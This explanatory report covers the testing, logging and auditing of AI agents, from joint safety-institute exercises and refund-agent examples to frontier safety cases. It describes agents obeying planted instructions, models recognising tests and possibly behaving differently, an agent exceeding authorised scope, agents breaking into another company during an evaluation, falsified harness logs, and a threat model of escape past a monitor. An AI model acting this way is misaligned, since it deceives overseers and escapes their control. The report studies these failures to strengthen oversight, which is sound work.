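In July 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes published the first results of a joint exercise in testing agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is useful mainly for what it shows about grading. In the part of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were innocent but contained planted instructions, and some were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely.

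The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. The graders failed agents for dangerous behavior, but also for refusing an innocent request or being unable to carry it out, so the smaller model's 77% failure rate overstates how often it behaved dangerously. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A bank would need to count these failures separately from dangerous behavior, because an agent that crashes when a customer asks for $500 hasn't lost any money.

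Two other models graded the results alongside human annotators. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The model graders were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, they classified a transfer from stolen accounts as harmless.

Lenient grading weakens the 3/n bound, which assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader misses three failures in ten, 5,000 apparent passes support an upper bound of about 0.09% on the failure rate, instead of 0.06%. For refunds, the tester can do better by checking the payment account and counting the money that left it.

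The exercise also shows why a single run of each task isn't enough. In a separate part on cybersecurity skills, two models attempted the same 79 tasks repeatedly. Each model had mixed results on about half the tasks (49% for one, 57% for the other), succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. Five runs of each task gave most of the available improvement in the estimate of the success rate. Five is a reasonable number for measuring a skill that works half the time, but far too few to reliably detect a fault that appears once in a thousand runs.

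Agents can also fail when no one is attacking them. A follow-up by Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) focused on leaks during ordinary use, such as when an agent fails to recognize that data is sensitive. A refund agent could likewise misread "$1,500" as "$150" in an honest request, so its tests should include routine requests as well as hostile ones.

### Test environments that differ from production

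The tools in the joint exercise were simulated, which kept real people safe but affected the results. For example, agents kept using search terms that work on a real code-search service but that the simulated tool did not accept. In other tasks, an agent treated planted instructions as plain text and copied them. It passed, but a more realistic version of the attack might have worked.

An agent's resistance to attack can differ greatly between environments. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which puts the 3/n bound on its success rate at 1.5%. In an environment where the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without those safeguards and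 57.1% with them. A vendor therefore can't use the coding result to show that an agent that clicks through web pages is equally resistant.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research which found that small choices in benchmark design can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Testing the refund agent without the payment tool's coded cap would make the system look worse than it is, while a test in which every customer has a tidy order history might make it look better.

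### Models that detect the test

Some models can tell tests from real use and behave differently in the two. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can bias results either way. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In an apparent example of the second kind from the joint exercise, an agent invented personal details for a false identity application, then cautioned that people should use such simulations responsibly.

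Recent measurements suggest that models often detect that they are being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely separate tests from real use. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested does not always appear in what it writes.

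It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports only modest effects so far in Sonnet 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they did when they didn't mention one. It also cites evidence that detecting a test and acting on it are separate abilities, so a high detection rate doesn't by itself show that a model is gaming its tests. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

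After an evaluation of one of its agents ended in a real intrusion, OpenAI built a test in which an older model exceeded its authorised scope 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In a later revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

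A tester can exclude the runs in which the model mentions a test. If that removed 41% of 5,000 clean runs, about 2,950 would remain and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.06% to 0.10%. This is only a partial correction, because some test awareness doesn't show in the text. Testers can also make the test requests harder to recognize by sending them through the normal customer channel, among genuine complaints, with plausible names and amounts. A cap in the refund tool's code avoids the problem altogether, because it applies whether or not the model recognizes a test.

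### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the configuration that the tester examined, and changing the model can change the result. Kurakin and colleagues found that, against the same strong attacker with 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 3%. A vendor that tested its agent on Argon and then moved to a Flash model to save money could not justify quoting the earlier result, even if the prompt, tools and supplier stayed the same.

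*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) studies agents that employees without engineering training build for their own departments. Even if nobody at the company changes them, these agents can degrade silently when a supplier updates the model, a connected service changes its interface or a permission expires. In the legal department of one large aerospace company, nobody could say how they would find out that an agent had stopped working correctly.

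Levy and Berger propose listing everything an agent depends on and repeating a set of checks on a schedule and after each relevant change. Their prototype reports a property as unknown when there isn't enough evidence to determine it, which is a good rule for any test report. The prototype gave the expected answers in six scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the answers, so its detection rate in real companies has not been measured.

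A result can also go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attacker ran on the same model, but in only 34% when the attacker ran on Argon. A test of an agent on 3.8 Flash before Argon existed would have given an accurate result that Argon's release made obsolete. Operators therefore need to retest on a regular schedule as well as after changes to the agent.

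### BSI's performance assessment

BSI, whose auditors also take part in AIUC-1, launched a scheme in October 2026 that consists only of testing. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent tests of applications built on language models, using what it calls "defined, measurable criteria". The assessor tests the finished application instead of the underlying model, so the results reflect the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists chatbots, document-search systems and summarisation tools among the applications covered.

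The tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant to the context, whether the language is toxic, and how good a summary is. The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. A separate BSI scheme assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product and leads to a certificate.

The listed measures all concern what the application writes. If the refund agent pays a dishonest customer $500 and replies, "Your refund of $500 is on its way," the reply is correct, relevant and polite. To use BSI's assessment as support for a claim about its refund limit, a company would need to agree with BSI on an additional test of payments. It should also ask for the pass mark and the number of test cases, since the 3/n rule applies to BSI's tests too.

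### What a usable test report contains

A bank that knows only that an agent passed 5,000 security tests cannot apply any of the reasoning above. It needs at least the following details.

| Part of the report | What it would state for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, prompt, tools, permissions, memory and approval threshold, with the date and the safeguards in force |
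| Conditions | Whether payments were simulated; who attacked, with what knowledge and budget; whether they could adapt; how many attempts they had |
| Grading | Whether people, software or payment records decided the outcome, and how often the graders were wrong |
| Acceptance threshold | The highest failure rate that the vendor would accept, fixed before the test |
| Results | Attempts and failures for each control, including unclear cases and signs that the model detected the test |
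| Fixes and retests | Each change made after a failure, and the results of new tests on the changed version |
| Validity | The changes and the date after which the result no longer applies |

A CAISI experiment gives a good reason to report each control separately. Five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, had an average success rate of 57%, but some succeeded far more often than others. The average rose to 80% when attackers had 25 attempts. Reporting only the first average would hide both the most dangerous task and how much repeated attempts raised the success rate.

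The acceptance threshold should follow from how much harm the operator can tolerate. If a vendor's agent pays 1.46 million refunds a year and the vendor will accept no more than ten unauthorised payments, the tolerable rate is about 0.0007%. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take roughly 440,000 clean tests under realistic conditions. Few vendors will pay for that, and moving the limit from the prompt into the refund tool is cheaper. The calculation is still worth doing before testing starts because it shows the vendor that a limit written only in the prompt cannot meet the target at a reasonable cost.

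Reports most easily mislead in how they treat failures. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 5,000 tests, an engineer rewrites the prompt, and the agent then passes those three. Summarizing this as "all issues resolved" would be natural but misleading, because the new version has passed only three tests. The upper bound on the failure rate from the original run, about 0.16%, applies to the old version. Repeating all 5,000 tests would show whether the new prompt had broken something else, but the engineer may have written the prompt with those tests in mind. The tester therefore needs attacks the engineer has not seen, and the count for the new version starts from zero.

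## Logs and other records of what an agent did

A test shows what an agent does under test conditions, so an auditor who wants to know what it did for real customers in March needs records from March. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to ask for such records. But an operator can keep all of them and still be unable to prove a particular claim about its agent, partly because the software that runs the agent usually also writes the log.

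### The duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee these systems be able to understand their limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In July 2026 the EU postponed both duties, to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao notes that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that screens job applicants probably counts as high-risk, but a refund agent probably does not.

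The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft that is more specific about what a log should contain. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, published the July version, and an IETF working group has since adopted the text as the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). It builds on OAuth, a widely used method in which an authorisation server issues each permission as a "grant", so that an agent can use a service without having the user's password. The IETF (2026) text requires durable, tamper-evident audit logs in which each event records at least:

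- the agent's verified identity;
- the user or system it was acting for, if any;
- the tool or resource it wanted to use;
- the action it requested, and whether the server allowed it;
- the time, and an identifier that links related events;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason.

The list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. A log with all seven fields could show that the refund agent requested a payment to a customer and that the server approved it, but a refund of $150 would look the same as one of $1,500. Zhao points out this gap and notes that the OWASP list of agent risks does call for these details. AIMS also leaves the policy and compliance criteria up to each deployment, and it is not binding because it is a draft.

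Two other drafts deal with who keeps the records. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes that every participant in a task write its own record, with independent third-party logging as an option. Another, stricter draft posted with the IETF calls for records that an outsider can verify without the operator's cooperation and in which omissions are detectable, because operators can change the logs they control.

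None of these texts tells an auditor which record would settle a given claim.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao proposes fixing the terms of the check before anyone looks at the evidence. A claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

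An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that any action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if every recorded action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured all such actions. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The rule is stricter than an accountant's because Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality. One unapproved email among 10,000 contradicts the claim that a person approved them all, so the method suits checking promises that contain the word "every". Zhao applies it to six common claims.

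| Claim | Records that would settle it | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers of the model, tools and system controls from actual runs, matched with the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | The log, compared in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
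| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a user approved, covering the action and its details, and valid when the action ran | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The text of the policy in force, applied to the two kinds of record above | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; a comparison with a record that the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
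| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive privileges | The version evaluated, results for each data source next to a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

### An email claim in five states

Zhao works through one claim in detail. The records were invented for teaching and no agent was run, so the case illustrates the method but provides no evidence of how well it works in practice.

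A firm uses an agent to read the documents in one legal matter, summarise them and email them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Because that statement doesn't include a policy, period or record, Zhao replaces it with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does.

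Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery.

The new claim is narrower than the original. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient, and emails without attachments are out of scope, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of a message without breaking P-7. This might surprise a client who had heard only the original statement, so the firm has good reason to publish the longer version.

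In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step, but it records no emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

In State B, all three records agree on one email. At 10:02:11, the server logged a user's approval for a particular recipient and attachment. Four seconds later, the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash. This email complied with P-7. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

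**State C.** The agent's log contains a chat-window confirmation for an email to a press address, but no grant. The gateway confirms that the email was delivered. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers the email, which contradicts the claim.

AIMS states that a user's confirmations in the chat window, even when the user meant them, "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the server. It suggests passing the question to the server, which can send a notification to the user's phone, so that the agent no longer records its own permission. The draft notes that confirmations in the middle of a task may need more design work.

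**State D.** For another email, the agent's log lacks both a grant and the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor can't find an approval, but one may have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error. She reports the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

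**State E.** The agent's log has a valid signature. It lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Until another record identifies the sender, the fourth email is also undecidable.

States C and D show a weakness in the incentives, because careless record-keeping can protect an operator from the worst verdict. If the firm in State C had lost its server log, the verdict on that email would have been undecidable instead of a violation. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A customer can settle this by contract, for example by treating an undecidable payment as unapproved.

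### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao derives three conditions that evidence about agents has to meet. They follow from a simple argument about two possible histories.

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both approved. Now suppose it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same thing in both cases, so she has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable".

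The first condition is *coverage*. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no violation went unrecorded. The gateway's log can provide this evidence if every external email has to pass through the gateway. If the agent can also send email from a private account through a web browser, the gateway's log may also miss violations, so it can't rule them out.

The second condition is *authorisation*. The policy requires a person to approve this attachment for this recipient, so an independent record has to show the approval, the attachment and the recipient. Otherwise the records would be the same if nobody had approved the email, or if somebody had approved a different attachment. For payments, AIMS describes a short-lived token bound to one transaction, which cannot be reused with a different amount. If a manager's approval were bound to such a token, the agent could not obtain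 approval for $150 and then pay $1,500.

The third condition is to check the log's completeness separately from its integrity. Signing the log does not change the argument about March, because the signed entries stay the same if the agent never logs an email. This condition formally adds little to the first, but it matters because vendors often offer signed logs as audit trails.

These conditions are necessary, but Zhao does not claim that they are sufficient. The proofs also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. This assumption is harmless for the email claim, since inventing an approved email does not help hide an unapproved one. It would matter for a claim such as "the agent explained every refusal to the customer", which an operator could appear to satisfy by inventing explanations that nobody received.

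### Signed logs that are false

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so if somebody later edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. A signature shows which key signed the entries. To prevent the operator from rewriting the whole chain and signing it again, another party can hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash. Together these measures provide good evidence that nobody has altered the log since the checkpoint. They can't reveal events that were never logged, because if the agent makes four payments and records three, the three entries still form a valid chain.

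In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false logs from coding agents. An agent's harness is the software that runs it, passes messages between the model and the tools, and writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had not written in the other 14. The hash chain was valid every time, but a second log, kept by a separate program outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsifications.

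Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to falsify them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found only 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but nothing in those 33 showed that they were incomplete.

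Careful reading often fails to detect altered records. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to judge whether records had been altered. One of the best models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. The human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

Comparing the two logs worked much better. With all the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. In an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because those exceptions did not yet cover harmless differences between formats. An auditor working with a new log format should expect similar false alarms at first.

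The second log has to record both what the model was told and what actually happened. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The log of messages to the model contained the same false result, but the log of processes on the computer revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the test had failed. A payment tool could similarly report $150 to an agent while paying $1,500, and only a record from the payment side would reveal the difference.

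They also assumed that whoever ran the second log was honest. To check that log against a source outside the operator's control, they retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. This suggests that a bank that distrusts the retailer could use the provider's copies to see what the model asked the refund tool to do. The payment processor's list would show how much money moved. The evidence so far comes from five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how well the comparison works for long-running business agents.

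Counting can also reveal omissions. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a coverage rate C = M/N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number of those for which someone has found and validated one. If the retailer's complaints system shows 500 cases closed with a refund and the agent's log contains 490 of those refunds, coverage is 98%. N has to come from a source other than the log, because otherwise both numbers would omit the ten missing refunds and coverage would always be 100%. Even a true 100% would not reveal a payment made without a complaint, because N would not include it.

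### What a usable record contains

Completeness is only one requirement. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five "dimensions", each corresponding to a question an auditor has to answer after an incident. The examples below adapt theirs.

| Dimension | Question | A log that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent queried a database, but not what it asked or received |
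| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows an approved email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that called a service, but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | It is an ordinary database table that staff can edit |

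If a policy requires approval before payment but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether any payment complied, however many entries the log contains. An operator can find such gaps before launch by checking that the log has the fields needed to apply each rule in the policy.

Nian and colleagues rank evidence integrity on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The falsified logs in Dai's experiment would have reached the third step. The scale measures how hard it is to change a record after the software has written it. A buyer who is told that a log has "the highest integrity level" therefore still has to ask who wrote the log and what else could reveal a gap in it.

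Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show how far current practice falls short. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

The scanner uses static analysis, meaning it reads the code without running it. It can find a function that passes the model's text straight to the command line, but it can't determine whether an attacker could reach that function, whether the operator runs it in a sealed environment, or whether anything has gone wrong. The 617 findings are therefore possible weaknesses, and some are likely to be false alarms, since the scanner placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. Several of the projects are research software, so the totals are a poor guide to commercial products.

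Another benchmark shows how imprecise static checks can be. CatchBench, which Zhao helped to build, contains 1,187 agent configurations, some of which grant more access than the task needs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score, five rules based on OWASP guidance together scored 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. The rules did much better on configurations from some sources than from others, but an auditor who received only the overall score would have little reason to rely on them.

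Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings measure security and not auditability, but argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The connection is looser than they suggest, because a tool that runs any command the model sends could still log each command faithfully, and a very secure tool could log nothing. Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They searched sixteen agent frameworks for records that an outsider could check and found none, although AI models made those judgements from the source code and no person checked them.

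Better records appear to be practical. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of the full call and the decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds that a model takes to respond. This answers the objection that detailed logging would slow agents down. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but 48 fixed attacks are too few to show that it is a strong defence.

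When there are no logs, an auditor may sometimes still be able to work out part of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing, so that someone with the key can estimate which agent wrote which passage. This can help assign responsibility for a text, but it can't show whether an action complied with a policy. The operator also has to install it before anything goes wrong.

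### Actions and reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues against relying on that text to explain why an agent did something. The board's consultation report recommended logging the model's reasoning in several places, but an annex to the same report repeated IMDA's doubt that such text is faithful. For example, a refund agent might write that it checked the customer's order history when it never opened the file, and an auditor who accepted that explanation would record a check that did not happen.

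AIUC proposes that companies keep execution records instead. These contain the inputs and outputs, the documents the agent retrieved, each tool call with its details and result, the identities and permissions used, the outcomes of automatic policy checks, human approvals and overrides, and what happened as a result. For the refund agent, the record would show whether it opened the order history, how much it asked to pay, and whether the refund tool allowed the payment. These records include the amounts and recipients that AIMS omits.

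A log also includes blocked attempts, which a final answer can hide. *Towards ProofWeave* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless-looking answer is compatible with three histories: the agent never tried anything risky, it tried and a control stopped it, or it succeeded and left no trace in the answer. The difference matters for judging a control. A log showing that the tool refused all forty attempts to pay more than $200 provides some evidence that the limit works, whereas a log with no such attempts does not.

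AIUC describes execution records as verifiable, but this is only partly true. If the retailer writes the log of tool calls, that log is no more independent than the record of the model's reasoning. The log is easier to check, though, because other parties often have matching records. For example, the payment processor can confirm a payment. Nobody else can confirm what a model was "thinking", because even a perfect copy of the reasoning from the model provider would prove only that the model wrote those words.

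There is still good reason to keep the agent's reasoning as a supplement. AIUC accepts this as long as readers treat model-written summaries as unverified explanations. Suppose the agent pays a false claim and its reasoning mentions a note from a manager. The investigator can look for the note, find that the customer planted it in the complaint, and search other complaints for the same wording. The payment record alone would not have led her to the note. If the reasoning had not mentioned a note, that would have been only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because a model can follow a planted instruction without mentioning it in its reasoning.

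### Privacy, storage and confidentiality

Storage is the easiest requirement to estimate. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the second log needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. As stored, it took up 2.78 times the space, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the team kept every copy. Suppose an agent handles 1.46 million refunds a year and writes 50 kilobytes for each. The original log would take up 73 gigabytes, and the second would add about 200 at the higher ratio. Both logs would fit on an ordinary laptop, although agents that work for hours or process images would need much more space.

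Privacy is a harder problem because a complete record of the refund agent's inputs contains names, addresses and sometimes the medical reason for returning a product. Keeping a second log doubles the number of places from which this information can leak. Logs can also help attackers. AIMS warns that someone who finds an access token in a log file could use it to start a new transaction for a larger amount, and recommends logging the token's identifier or hash instead.

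ProofWeave applies the same idea more widely. It links the agent's intended action, the control's decision and the policy in force in one signed record. The record contains hashes and encrypted references in place of raw prompts, credentials and full model responses. Lupo and colleagues estimate, from assumed record sizes rather than measurements, that this would reduce storage for one software project from 0.79 to 0.15 mebibytes. They acknowledge that their log can't prove that every event was reported.

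An auditor can use a hash in the log to confirm that a complaint is the original, but only if somebody has kept the complaint. Hashes also fail to hide a value when there are few possibilities. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts from one cent to $1,000, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then the auditor needs the secret to check the hash.

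Brömme describes a similar trade-off in sending checkpoints to an outside party. Sending one after every event costs more than sending them in batches and reveals when the company is active, but it establishes the time of each event more precisely and leaves a shorter period in which somebody could change the log unnoticed.

Confidentiality mostly affects who may read the records. AIUC warns that stored reasoning can expose trade secrets or legally privileged material, and so can prompts and retrieved documents. A retailer will hesitate to give its bank the full record of how its agent judges complaints, and its software supplier may forbid sharing it. An independent auditor can read the records under a confidentiality agreement and report only the verdict, but then the bank has to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence.

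Zhao advises that the second record hold only the fields needed to decide the claim, and that the company limit who can access them and how long it keeps them. For the email claim, the gateway could keep the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, and discard the message itself. Those fields are enough to check whether the firm kept its promise about attachments. If a client later complained that the agent had pasted a confidential paragraph into the body of an email, the record could show only that the gateway had delivered a message.

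## Safety cases and outside investigators at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use agents to write code and run experiments internally, often before the public can use the model. The worst failures of these agents would be rare and severe, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment and attacking other people's computers. A retailer whose refund agent overpays one customer in a thousand can find the loss in its accounts within weeks, but a frontier developer can't wait for enough severe failures to estimate their rate. It has to argue from designs, tests and records that they are unlikely. Much of that evidence is confidential, so only people with privileged access can check the argument.

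### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about developing a model, including training it and adding safeguards, as well as deploying it. This matters for agents because they can do damage during training, before anyone has decided to release them.

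Suppose a developer wants a new coding agent to do research inside one computer cluster during March. The safety case starts with the claim that this version of the agent will not cause serious damage to any computer outside the cluster during that month. "The agent is contained" would be too vague to check. The developer then splits the claim into sub-claims, attaches evidence to each, and writes down what could still be wrong.

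| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster has no usable route to other systems | Network settings; 300 break-out attempts by the developer's strongest agents, all unsuccessful | A shared service, such as a store of saved web pages, might offer a route that nobody tried |
| If the agent finds a route, a monitor pauses it in time | 200 staged break-outs, of which the monitor caught 190 | A real attempt might be subtler than the staged ones |
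| The agent seldom tries to get out | Records from training; tests that gave it a reason to leave | It may have recognised the tests |
| The agent running in March is the one that the developer tested | Model identifiers and change records | Someone may train it further during the month |

The first two rows allow a rough calculation. With no successes in 300 attempts, the 3/n rule puts the chance of a successful break-out at no more than about 1% per attempt. The monitor missed 5% of staged break-outs. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, or one unstopped break-out in 2,000 attempts. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful. An agent clever enough to find a hidden route may also be clever enough to look harmless to the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the successful break-outs, the figure would be 0.5%. A good safety case would acknowledge this possible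 dependence and include tests of both safeguards together.

A reviewer might find the evidence for a sub-claim too weak, for example because the 300 attempts were 30 ideas tried ten times each. Or she might accept all four sub-claims but still reject the conclusion, because the agent could persuade an employee to run its code on a computer outside the cluster, which none of the rows covers. Room for this second kind of criticism is the main advantage of a safety case over a checklist, since an auditor can tick every item on a checklist without asking whether the items add up to safety.

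The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and usually wants it to succeed. A long, well-organised case can make an omission harder to notice. The developer therefore needs to set the acceptable level of risk before collecting the evidence, and the reviewer needs time to build the opposite case, in which the agent escapes containment.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

On 29 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI doubted that safety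 cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

Evidence about how a developer's last model behaved in a sandbox may be a poor guide to the next one, which can have abilities its predecessor lacked. This is a fair reason to be modest about a safety case's conclusion, but a weaker reason to postpone writing one, because a developer that is unsure of its conclusion has more need to write down what the conclusion depends on.

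Many of the guidelines would supply evidence for a case like the one above. OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with saved versions of models still in training, and testing every service the model could touch, including internet caches. It recommends storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. It also recommends a live monitor that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run. Finally, it suggests tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress.

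OpenAI's language was firmer by 18 November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has "introduced". It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to outside users. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

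These are still a company's statements about itself. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either happens. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, is better evidence that the reviews have consequences, because delaying a product costs a company revenue. The decision doesn't show whether the argument for any particular training run was sound. To judge that, an outsider would have to read the safety case and check the evidence behind it.

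### What the laws and agreements require

Only some of the texts that call for outside checking are binding.

| Instrument | Status | Who checks | Evidence it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law; audits from 2028 | An independent third party, every year | Unredacted safety documents and other necessary materials; an assessment of internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills introduced in 2025, which bind nobody unless enacted | Private certifying bodies (SB 813); auditors enrolled with the state (AB 1405) | Left largely to the certifying bodies and auditors |
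| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act's own duties are binding | Whoever the company makes responsible, reporting to its board; outside evaluators for some models | Assessments of how the company manages severe risks; model evaluations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Assessments of whether controls operate as intended |

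The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Its audit requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The requirement does not cover a company that builds a refund agent on someone else's model.

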